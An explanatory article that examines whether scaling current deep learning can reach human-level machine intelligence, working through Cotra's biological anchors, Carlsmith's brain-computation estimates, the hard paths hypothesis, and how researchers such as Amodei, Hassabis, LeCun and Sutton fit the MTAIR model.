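# Whether Scaling Current Deep Learning Reaches Human-Level Machine Intelligence: The Hard Paths Hypothesis and the Evolutionary Anchor

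## What the question asks

Deep learning is a way of building software without writing out the rules for a task. Engineers set up a large network of simple arithmetic units, show it examples or let it attempt tasks, and adjust the network's internal numbers until its outputs improve. The chatbots, coding assistants and image generators of the 2020s come from this method, and much of their improvement has come from bigger networks, more data and more computing power. Forecasters have long disagreed about whether further increases in scale would eventually produce machines that match people at nearly all intellectual work. Some expect this to happen soon after training uses as much computation as a human brain performs while a person grows up, while others expect the method to stall however much is spent on it.

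Much of the argument draws on biology. The human brain is the only thing known to have reached human-level intelligence without copying it, so forecasters have tried to work out how much computation a brain performs, how much all the brains before it performed, and whether engineers can learn anything from either number.

### High-level machine intelligence

Later sections examine the dispute as Daniel Eth (2021) laid it out in *Paths To High-Level Machine Intelligence*. The post is part of a project, described in the overview *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, that tries to map where people disagree about catastrophic risk from advanced AI and to turn the map into software that accepts probability estimates.

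High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, means machines that can perform almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans perform, or can learn to perform them quickly by human standards. A thousand specialised programs that jointly cover these tasks would count, as would one versatile program. The definition includes planning a building site but not laying the bricks. It sets a high bar, because it also includes the work of managers, scientists and startup founders, who have to pick up unfamiliar subjects and deal with other people. It doesn't require consciousness or a humanlike way of thinking, and HLMI could exist before any employer used it.

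Eth and the project's other members chose this phrase over "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), "transformative AI" and "human-level machine intelligence" because many people think those terms carry contested assumptions about what intelligence is or what advanced AI will look like. For example, "AGI" can suggest one program with one general faculty, and some researchers doubt that general intelligence is a coherent idea.

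"Transformative AI" avoids that problem because it is defined by effects rather than abilities. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described it as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles in two and a half years instead of about 25. Cotra thought that a system somewhat less capable than a human could have this effect, and that the lower bar might reduce the computation needed by a factor of ten. Her estimates, on which much of the debate relies, are therefore for a slightly easier target than HLMI. The difference is small compared with her uncertainty about the computation required, which spanned a factor of about 10²².

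### Current deep learning

In the MTAIR model, current deep learning is one of several routes to HLMI. Others include running something like biological evolution on computers, simulating a brain, and combining neural networks with hand-written symbolic rules. Unlike these, current deep learning starts with large, many-layered neural networks that are almost blank and trains them by local search.

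A neural network computes its output through a long series of multiplications and additions that depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. A large network has many billions of them. "Almost blank" means that the parameters begin at random values. Engineers put in no vocabulary, grammar or physics, so the network can acquire these only through training. In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, Richard Ngo (2020) similarly assumed that future systems would be powerful general-purpose learners whose content would come mainly from the data, tasks and feedback they trained on, which he called the training environment.

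Local search is like walking through hilly country in fog, looking for low ground. Each spot on the map stands for one setting of the network's parameters, and the height of the ground there is the loss, a number for how badly the network performs its training task. The whole terrain is called the loss landscape. The walker can't see anything but can feel which way the ground slopes, take a step downhill, and repeat. Gradient descent does the same with calculus. At each step, the computer works out the direction in which the loss rises fastest and moves all the parameters a little way in the opposite direction. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent, estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples, which takes less computation but makes the path jittery.

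The walker may also get stuck in a local minimum, a hollow where every direction leads up, even if a far deeper valley lies over the next ridge. A map has only two dimensions, but a real loss landscape has as many as the network has parameters, and a spot is a trap only if the ground rises along every one of them. Whether training runs still get stuck short of general intelligence is one of the points in dispute. The landscape also depends on the training environment, so changing the data can open or close a downhill path.

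The category includes "business-as-usual" advances, such as better network designs and variants of gradient descent, because nobody expects the methods to stay the same. These advances mainly reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. For example, an image classifier from 2019 needed about 44 times less computation to match a well-known one from 2012. Cotra relied on that figure in her forecast, and Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues that it led her to underestimate progress on the most advanced systems.

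It is not clear exactly what counts as current deep learning. Around 2024, developers began making models use much more computation on a problem before answering it. Alexander regards this as a kink in the trend rather than a new paradigm, which would make it part of current deep learning. Someone who regards it as a new method could accept every fact about recent progress and still deny that the deep learning of 2021 was enough.

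### Computation and scaling laws

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in something like scientific notation. A count of FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures its speed. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. A machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, to do that much. Forecasters usually compare such numbers in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is three orders of magnitude larger than GPT-3's.

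Training a system takes far more computation than using it once. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

Progress depends on computation, data and algorithms, but only computation has a standard unit. In a 2022 summary of Cotra's work, the research organisation Epoch AI also gives a historical reason to track computation. Many of the designs that succeeded in the deep learning era were decades old, and they became competitive only when researchers had enough computation to run them at scale.

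Scaling means raising the computation, the size of the network and the amount of data while the basic method stays the same. A scaling law is an equation, fitted to a series of training runs, that relates the loss to one of these quantities. In the simplest form the loss *L* falls as a power of the computation *C*:

*L* = *a* × *C*⁻ᵇ

Here *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from the runs. Many published versions add another constant for the part of the data that no system could predict.

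A language model's loss measures its prediction errors. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next words in a text, and the loss is high when the word that follows had a low probability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist argues for tracking the loss, uses an equivalent measure called perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

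Suppose, for illustration, that *b* is 0.05 and that a network reaches a loss of 3.0 after 10²¹ FLOP. Each tenfold increase in computation then multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 0.89.

| Training computation (FLOP) | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 3.00 | 20.1 |
| 10²² | 2.67 | 14.5 |
| 10²³ | 2.38 | 10.8 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.12 | 8.4 |

At this rate, halving the loss takes about a million times the computation. The improvement is predictable, but the loss measures only how well a system predicts, and the equation has no term for what the system can do. A fall in loss from 2.38 to 2.12 might come with the ability to check a proof or with nothing a user would notice, so people who agree about the curve can still disagree about whether it leads to HLMI.

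A scaling law also does not predict when loss will reach a given level, because the timing depends on spending and on improvements in method. The loss of OpenAI's models fell about seven times faster from early 2026 than it had from 2022 through 2025 (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

### The brain's computation

To compare training runs with brains, forecasters need a figure for the brain in the same units. They usually use Carlsmith's estimate for Open Philanthropy, for which he consulted more than 30 experts. He thought it more likely than not that a computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second could match the brain at any cognitive task if it had suitable software. He found estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ plausible, and put the chance that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent.

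The range comes mostly from counting signals between cells. A shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, sets out the arithmetic. A brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, connected by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, synapses receive 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ electrical pulses each second. A very simple model of a pulse's effect on the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated, which brings the total to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Modeling whether each neuron fires takes 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second per neuron, which gives the same range for the whole brain. He argues that learning probably fits within this range too, and that the brain's other signals are too slow, too rare or too imprecise to add much.

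Other methods gave less precise answers. One scales up from a part of the nervous system that computers can already imitate. An early estimate for the retina by the roboticist Hans Moravec implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain, while newer neural-network models of the retina imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith gave these estimates less weight because the retina is unusual tissue and the newer models may use more computation than necessary. He also used the brain's energy consumption to set an upper bound, and looked briefly at how much information its parts exchange.

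Carlsmith stresses that the figure is uncertain. His experts were not a representative sample, and he suspected that they leaned towards low estimates. One detailed model of a single neuron could raise the total for the brain to about 10²¹. Cotra accepted the central figure, but she told Filan that many people find the reasoning too simple for such a mysterious organ and expect the brain to do more computation than the estimate includes. The figure could also be too high. Carlsmith compares his task to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge, though far fewer might be enough.

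The central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is for running a brain-like system and doesn't include what it would take to develop one. In 2020 the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, ran at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, 400 times that estimate, but nobody had software that would make it think like a person.

### Where the argument came from

Early forecasters mostly ignored that gap. Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated when a computer as powerful as a brain would become affordable, and forecasts of this kind tended to put human-level AI between 2010 and 2030. Moravec also argued from evolution. Birds and insects had shown that heavy objects could fly before any engineer built one that did, and he wrote in 1976 that intelligent animals should give similar confidence about intelligent machines. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated this argument as a short syllogism: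 evolution produced human intelligence, and if evolution can do it, people probably can too, before long.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, pointed out that this reasoning is weakened by an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Every evolved civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, whether that happens on most planets with life or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so human existence alone does not show how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom thought that other evidence could wholly or partly overcome this problem, depending on unsettled questions of how to reason about such effects.

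In July 2020 Ngo applied the same caution to machine learning. Our ancestors' environment produced general intelligence, but that does not show that most training environments would. Perhaps few of them would, a possibility he named the hard paths hypothesis.

Cotra was meanwhile working out how to get from the computation needed to run a brain to the computation needed to produce one. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, is dated July 2020, and she posted it on the forum LessWrong that September as *Draft report on AI timelines*. A biological anchor is an estimate of the computation needed to train a human-level system, based on a biological process that produced intelligence. Cotra started from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and raised it to 10¹⁶ for her hypothetical machine because she thought human designs still tend to be less efficient than biological ones. She then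 calculated six anchors. The smallest is based on one person's growth to adulthood, and the largest on the whole history of nervous systems.

Eth combined these ideas in September 2021. The MTAIR model adapts Cotra's anchors and adds another that extrapolates from deep learning's record on benchmarks. It also includes the hard paths hypothesis and the possibility that evolution on Earth was lucky. The model can represent both confidence that deep learning will reach HLMI and confidence that it cannot by changing the values of the same few inputs.

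## The two positions and what each must assume

In the MTAIR model, current deep learning reaches HLMI on the first date when a project can afford enough computation and also has enough training data of the right kind and of good enough quality. Neither makes up for a lack of the other. If the computation becomes affordable in 2030 and the data becomes available in 2045, the model's date for HLMI is 2045. If nobody ever assembles the data, current deep learning never reaches HLMI in the model.

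The condition on computation is an inequality:

*B* / *p* ≥ *R* / *A*

Here *B* is the largest budget available to a project in a given year and *p* is the price of one FLOP that year, so the left side is the number of FLOP that budget can buy. *R* is the computation that the methods of 2021 would need to train an HLMI, and *A* is the factor by which better algorithms have since cut that requirement. Eth and colleagues estimated *B*, *p* and *A* mostly by extending trends. No trend gives *R* directly, so they estimated it from five anchors.

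### The anchors and their weights

The lowest estimate is the lifetime anchor, which is the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, multiplied by a factor for the head start that evolution gives a newborn. The highest is the evolutionary anchor, which is the computation that all nervous systems performed from the first neurons to humans. Cotra put it at about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Three other anchors lie between them. The genome anchor assumes a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and uses scaling laws to estimate the computation needed to train it. The neural network anchor does the same for a network that performs about as much computation as a brain when it runs. The capability extrapolation anchor extends the trend of benchmark scores against training computation until the scores reach human level.

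All three depend on the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to a system's parameters helped. If the amount of training needed rises in proportion to this length, a skill with feedback after a year takes about 30 million times as much training as one with feedback after a second. Eth left open whether the relationship is proportional and gave a reason to doubt it. A 1,000-page book might take 100 times as long to write as a 10-page one, but learning to write it presumably doesn't take 100 times as much training.

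To get a single estimate of *R*, the model gives each anchor a weight and adds up the results. Taken literally, this goes badly wrong. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident that HLMI needs 10²⁷ FLOP and puts the other 10 percent on 10⁴¹. The weighted average is

0.9 × 10²⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁴¹ ≈ 10⁴⁰

and it would still be about 10⁴⁰ if the first figure were 10²⁴ or 10³³. The hypothesis this person thinks is probably right has no effect on the answer. Averaging the exponents instead gives about 10²⁸, which looks more reasonable but is a requirement that neither hypothesis predicts.

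Each anchor can be read as a hypothesis about how much computation HLMI requires, and its weight as the probability that the hypothesis is correct. In the example, a project with 10³⁰ FLOP has a 90 percent chance of having enough, and the chance stays at 90 percent until a project has 10⁴¹. Eth planned to replace each single figure with a lognormal distribution, a bell curve over orders of magnitude, which would make the probability rise gradually instead of in jumps.

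### What each side assumes

The optimist expects HLMI soon after training uses as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, perhaps because a somewhat larger training run can replace what evolution built into the newborn brain. To represent this view, a user of the model puts most weight on the lifetime anchor and answers "no" to the hard paths hypothesis, the claim that few training environments straightforwardly favour general intelligence.

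A sceptic can accept the same hypothesis strongly enough to expect that nobody will assemble the right data, or can give most weight to a modified evolutionary anchor. This version adds the computation needed to simulate an environment and divides by a speedup factor, because engineers who ran evolution on purpose could avoid much of its waste. It also includes two factors that can make the required computation enormous. The luck factor is how many times more computation evolution would typically need to reach human intelligence than it used on Earth. The method factor is the computation deep learning needs relative to evolution, and it is above one if deep learning gets stuck where evolution did not.

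| Position | Main weight | Data | Evolution's luck | Getting stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | Lifetime anchor | Many environments would work | Little effect on the estimate | Little effect on the estimate |
| Sceptic about data | Any anchor | Few environments would work, and nobody will build one | Any view | Any view |
| Sceptic about luck | Modified evolutionary anchor | Any view | Very large luck factor | Any view |
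| Sceptic about method | Modified evolutionary anchor | Any view | Any view | Very large method factor |

The optimist does not need to say much about luck or getting stuck, because those two factors multiply only the evolutionary anchor. If evolution was so lucky that its 10⁴¹ FLOP should be 10⁶¹, someone who puts 90 percent of the weight on 10²⁷ would still assign a 90 percent chance of success at 10³⁰. A sceptic about luck therefore has to argue both that evolution was extraordinarily lucky and that it is the right comparison for a training run.

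A step towards human intelligence that almost never happens can also count as either luck or data, depending on why it is so rare. If it happened because Earth had an unusual environment, it counts in the model as support for the hard paths hypothesis and the luck factor stays at one, since engineers who copied that environment would not need the luck. If Earth's environment was ordinary and the step was improbable anyway, it raises the luck factor.

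### Three meanings of "can't"

People who say that deep learning can't reach HLMI may mean that no amount of computation or data would be enough. Some believe this about all machines. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) lists the possibility of non-biological intelligence among the non-technical questions that divide people who expect AI to transform society from people who doubt it. Others think that one design, such as the language model, can never reach HLMI but another could. The MTAIR model has no setting for impossibility, so a user who thinks that evolution was astronomically lucky can enter only a very large number, which makes success too improbable to expect.

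A different claim is that deep learning would work, but only with more computation than anyone can buy. A large luck or method factor implies this, and whether it is true depends on the year. The model allows for a government project costing about 1 percent of the richest country's GDP, roughly the scale of the Apollo programme, so the computation would have to be too expensive even for a project of that size.

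The factors have to be very large to delay success for long. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that each year hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, investment grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. These rates, which correspond to *p*, *B* and *A* in the inequality, together multiply effective computation by about ten a year. At that pace, a method factor of 1,000 delays success by only three years. A factor of 10²⁰ would delay it by 20 years if the pace held, but spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year for that long, since it would multiply by about 90 million. With flat spending and the other two trends unchanged, the delay would be about 31 years.

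The third claim is that deep learning would work with the right data, but nobody will gather it. This is partly a forecast about what people will pay for. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article in the AI publication Transformer, describes start-ups that pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads, which produces data that collecting text from the internet would not. Someone who holds the third claim has to argue that efforts like this will miss whatever matters, or that the useful environments are too hard to build even for people who know what they want.

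### How many things have to go right

Any one of the sceptical routes is enough to stop deep learning short of HLMI. The optimist must assume that a low anchor is roughly right, that somebody will pay for the computation, that suitable data exists, and that the gains from scaling will reach almost all the information-processing work that people do. This last assumption depends on whether more scale will keep improving performance and whether the abilities that scale produces are the ones general intelligence requires. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates these two questions.

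The optimist has many conditions to meet, but counting the assumptions on each side doesn't settle much without knowing how closely they are linked. If each of four conditions has an 80 percent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. If the four were either all true or all false, the chance would be 80 percent. The conditions probably aren't independent. In the MTAIR model, several of them depend on whether small improvements in intelligence are easy to make near the human level. If such improvements are easy, the lower anchors deserve more weight, the hard paths hypothesis is less likely, and deep learning is less likely to get stuck.

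How much an optimist has to prove also depends on how confident they are. Fisher and Severini discuss the wider question of whether AI will transform society, and distinguish people who think this inevitable from people who think it likely. They argue that those who think it inevitable carry a formidable burden of argument, and describe the sceptics as a varied group united mainly by disbelief. Similarly, someone who gives deep learning a 60 percent chance of reaching human-level intelligence can accept that each sceptical route might be right.

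Optimists can also reply that AI systems might help to find whatever is missing. Sarma and colleagues describe a version of scepticism that denies this too, holding that current systems cannot reach general intelligence and are not creative enough to invent a design that would. A sceptic who expects HLMI to be far off needs something like this stronger claim, because otherwise deep learning could fail on its own and still bring about its successor within a few years. In the MTAIR model that outcome would count as success by another route, so HLMI would arrive earlier than the sceptic expected even though deep learning alone had not been enough.

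### Who holds these views now

Researchers rarely argue from biological anchors in public, so placing them in the table takes some interpretation. Sarma and colleagues treat Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, as the prime example of someone who expects scaling to be enough. Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. At Davos in January 2026, he predicted that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. In a February 2025 blog post quoted by Fortune (2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view.

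Both belong in the optimist's row, but neither gives the lifetime anchor as the reason. Amodei describes a loop in which models that are good at coding and research build the next generation of models. In the inequality, this loop increases *A*, the improvement in algorithms. It is not evidence about how much computation a brain's development takes, so someone could share his forecast without putting any weight on the lifetime anchor.

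Many laboratory employees also think that very capable systems are near. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support tools to control the speed of automated AI development. The signatories wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, added that the laboratories were "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. These predictions could be right even if scaling alone is not enough, because the companies are also changing their methods.

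Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, is less sure. Transformer quotes him as saying that existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", and that there is about a 50 percent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. If weights are probabilities, his view puts half the weight on the optimist's row and half on the possibility that present methods fall short.

Several of Hassabis's researchers go further. Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that the current method, in which developers train a large model mostly on human text, refine it and then let it reason at length, won't reach human-level AGI. They list missing abilities such as working with almost unlimited context, continuing to learn after training, and making robust decisions in interactive settings, but they regard work on these as an evolution of the current approach. In MTAIR's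 terms, much of that work would be business-as-usual improvement, so a person could accept their whole assessment and still be an optimist about current deep learning.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, is the best-known opponent of the view that larger language models will reach human level. According to Sarma and colleagues, he argues that these models lack grounding in the senses, the capacity to plan, and a world model, which is an internal model that predicts events and the results of actions. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, learns by predicting a compressed description of what it will observe instead of every word or pixel. His start-up, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to develop world models.

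LeCun fits partly in the row about data, because he thinks text is the wrong material, and partly in the row about method, because he also objects to how language models learn. He fits neither well, because he expects his own neural networks to succeed. These are large networks trained on data by gradient descent, so they arguably count as current deep learning under Eth's definition. LeCun may therefore be an optimist about the question in the MTAIR model, even though he is sceptical about language models. In 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", with a chance of much longer.

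Richard Sutton has given arguments to both sides. He and Andrew Barto developed some of the basic methods of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards for successful actions. People often defend scaling with his "bitter lesson", that general methods with a lot of computation usually beat attempts to build in human knowledge. But Sutton also thinks that intelligence comes from acting and learning from the results, which training on human text doesn't provide. His former student David Silver took up this idea. In April 2026, after 13 years leading DeepMind's reinforcement learning research, Silver raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to build systems that learn without imitating human data.

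Sutton and Silver think the main problem is the training environment, so the row about data is closest to their view. Their view differs from that row on whether anyone can supply a better environment. Silver's earlier program AlphaZero beat specialised programs at several board games after practising against itself, and he is working on the assumption that something similar can work far beyond games. But most human work lacks the exact rules and clear winner of a board game, so AlphaZero is weak evidence that suitable environments for HLMI will be easy to build.

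Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped start the era of scaling with AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier whose success turned researchers towards deep learning. He divides the period since then into an age of research until 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and says the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". He is judging where the next large gains will come from, which doesn't imply that useful data is rare or that evolution was lucky. His view is closest to the row about method, but that row requires an enormous method factor, and he could think the missing idea is a few years away.

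Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs Unreasonable Labs, is a clearer example of a sceptic about method. He compares a language model to a net that developers can weave ever more densely without closing all the holes. He believes that a model with fixed parameters can recombine what it has stored but can't produce truly new ideas, and he wants to join language models to symbolic procedures, in which a program manipulates explicit concepts. The MTAIR model treats that combination as a separate route to HLMI. Cao comes closer to claiming that one design can't work than to making a claim about its cost.

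None of these researchers bases their case on evolutionary luck. According to Transformer, the sceptics all believe that evolution gave human minds some basic ingredient that training on text can't recreate. If they are right, the head-start factor is large and the lifetime anchor is too low an estimate for language models. But that wouldn't mean evolution needed unusual luck to find the ingredient.

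### Surveys of researchers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked researchers about scaling in a survey published in March 2025. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Of the 475 respondents, about 67 percent worked in academia and 19 percent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025).

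The result is hard to reconcile with the laboratory leaders' confidence, but it doesn't mean that three-quarters of researchers belong in the sceptical rows. Someone who expects success once developers add better memory and continual learning could reasonably answer that scaling current approaches is unlikely to work, and the MTAIR model might still classify that person as an optimist. The mix of respondents also matters, because academics outnumbered corporate researchers by more than three to one and companies train the largest models. Company researchers see unreleased results, though they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans. The survey is more than a year and a half old, so its respondents had not seen the systems of 2026.

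Newer surveys have asked about timing instead. In April and May 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which tracks the forecasts of AI specialists and of people with strong forecasting records, asked when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a commercial system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039.

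Multiplying the two medians gives a chance of roughly 20 percent by 2039, far below what Amodei's forecast implies. Part of the gap arises because the panel's target differs from his, as it includes a limit on cost and agreement among the panel's members. The dates also don't show which method the panellists expect to work. A panellist who expects AGI in 2050 may be counting on 24 more years of scaling or on an approach nobody has invented yet.

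## The human lifetime anchor

The optimist's forecast starts from the computation that one brain performs while a person grows up. Eighteen years is about 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds, and Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the total is

5.7 × 10⁸ × 10¹⁵ ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

The MTAIR model makes the same calculation per neuron, multiplying 86 billion neurons by the computation each performs in a year and then by 18 years. The two versions agree if a neuron performs about 12,000 FLOP per second. Cotra instead counted 32 years, or roughly a billion seconds, because she wanted the age at which people become most productive. Her total was 10²⁴ FLOP. She noted that counting from conception would make no material difference. The brain's speed affects the total much more. Over 18 years, Carlsmith's plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second gives a total between 6 × 10²¹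 and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, half the central lifetime estimate. GPT-3 could write fluent paragraphs but came nowhere near doing most human work, so a blank network evidently needs more than a child's worth of computation. Most of the optimist's case therefore depends on the head-start factor, the multiplier for what evolution has built into a newborn.

### Setting the head-start factor

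Cotra suggests that babies may be born with, for example, a sense of what faces look like, a grasp of how languages are structured, and an expectation that objects have edges and obey simple physics. Nobody knows how to measure the value of these directly, but the MTAIR model includes two indirect methods. One compares how slowly machines learn with how fast people do, and the other compares engineered artefacts in general with natural ones.

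Cotra converted training data into human time, counting a lifetime as 32 years. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. A person would need about 100 billion seconds to read that many, or roughly 100 lifetimes. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, had about 200 lifetimes of practice, and DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar had 10,000.

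These ratios compare amounts of data, and they can serve as a head-start factor only if the network is as large as a brain. GPT-3 was far smaller. Dividing its 3 × 10²³ FLOP by 100 billion seconds of reading gives 3 × 10¹² FLOP per second of experience, about a three-hundredth of Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. So GPT-3 had 100 lifetimes of data but used less computation than a brain does in one lifetime. A brain-sized network that learned as slowly as GPT-3 would need a head-start factor of 100 or more, and Cotra expected it to learn even more slowly, because larger networks need more data. She estimated that making a network ten times larger raises its training computation about a hundredfold.

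The second method relies on a brief investigation by Paul Christiano, one of Cotra's advisers, who compared human technologies with their natural counterparts. The technologies typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Cotra thought training a mind was more like manufacturing something than running it, which favoured the higher range.

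Based on this, she "somewhat arbitrarily" chose a median factor of 1,000. Her distribution had a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a long tail of larger values.

Multiplying a lifetime of 10²⁴ FLOP by 1,000 gives 10²⁷, but Epoch AI reports Cotra's final median for this anchor as about 10²⁸. The extra factor of ten comes from a separate adjustment. Cotra reasoned that if a transformative model needed no more computation than AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP, some company would already have built one. She therefore set the probability of such low requirements to zero, and reduced the probability of anything between 10²³ and 10²⁷ by an amount that shrank as the requirement rose. This removed about 30 percent of the distribution, all of it below the old median. The new median has half of the remaining 70 percent above it, or 35 percent of the original distribution, so 10²⁸ is the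 65th percentile of her first estimate.

Combining 10²⁸ with an 18-year childhood implies a factor of about 17,000. The biological part of the estimate alone has a factor of 1,000, which gives 6 × 10²⁶.

Cotra gave the hypothesis a weight of only 5 percent, partly because of the same reasoning about markets. AlphaStar cost around $1 million to train, and the hypothesis implied a good chance that $30 million to $1 billion would have been enough to train a transformative model in 2020. Several companies could afford that, and none had done it. But this is weak evidence about what larger runs would achieve, since a company may pass up a profitable experiment because its managers don't believe in it. Within six years of AlphaStar, the largest known training run had used about 5,000 times as much computation as AlphaStar did.

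One way the hypothesis could be true, according to Cotra, was if a network running at only 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP per second of experience were large enough and could learn from feedback that arrived within seconds. She thought the first condition quite unlikely, because it implied that human designs were much more efficient than the brain. But GPT-3 was close to that size, and predicting the next token gives feedback almost at once. If networks like GPT-3 do lead to HLMI, it will happen in a way that she considered unlikely.

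### What training runs have tested

If a training run uses as much compute as N human lifetimes and fails to produce HLMI, that is evidence against a head-start factor of N or less. The table counts one lifetime as 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the figure for 18 years.

| Model | Year | Training computation (FLOP) | Lifetimes of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 2019 | 10²³ | 0.2 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 0.5 |
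| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 4 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | about 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | about 800 |

The entry for GPT-4 is an outside estimate because OpenAI has not disclosed how much computation it used to train the model. The entry for xAI's Grok 4 comes from Epoch AI, which lists it as the largest known training run. Epoch AI also finds that the computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

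There may well have been larger runs. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, called on AI companies to publish the training computation of each model, which they know and could release at once. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic stated that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including training after the main run, and in many cases considerably less. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, but that the largest ones could have used more.

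These numbers make a factor of 1 or 10 very hard to defend for the methods of the early 2020s. A factor of 100 looks doubtful, and the largest known run reached a factor of about 1,000.

The table leaves out improvements in algorithms. Cotra's estimates were for the algorithms of 2020, and Grok 4 benefited from five years of improvements after GPT-3. She assumed that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the rate from 2020 to 2025 at about 3 times a year.

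| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain over five years | Grok 4 in 2020 terms (FLOP) | Lifetimes of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 3.7 times | 2 × 10²⁷ | about 3,000 |
| 3 times | 243 times | 10²⁹ | about 200,000 |

Cotra's median of 10²⁸ lies between the two results. The largest run is still short of it at her own rate, but at the faster rate developers passed it before Grok 4, which would rule out more than half of the probability in her lifetime hypothesis. That would be evidence against the hypothesis but wouldn't refute it, because the remaining probability is spread over much larger requirements. It's also unclear whether the faster rate applies. The apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and nobody can measure how much less computation HLMI needs now than in 2020, since nobody has built it.

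### Whether the claim can still be refuted

After each failure, an optimist can say that the head-start factor must be larger than people thought, and some of this is reasonable. Suppose someone gives equal probability to each order of magnitude from 1 to 1,000,000, so that their median is 1,000. If a run of 800 lifetimes fails to produce HLMI, it rules out factors up to 800, which held 48 percent of the probability, and the median rises to about 28,000. The person is right to raise their estimate, but they can't do so indefinitely, because a failed run of a million lifetimes would rule out the whole range and show that the claim was wrong.

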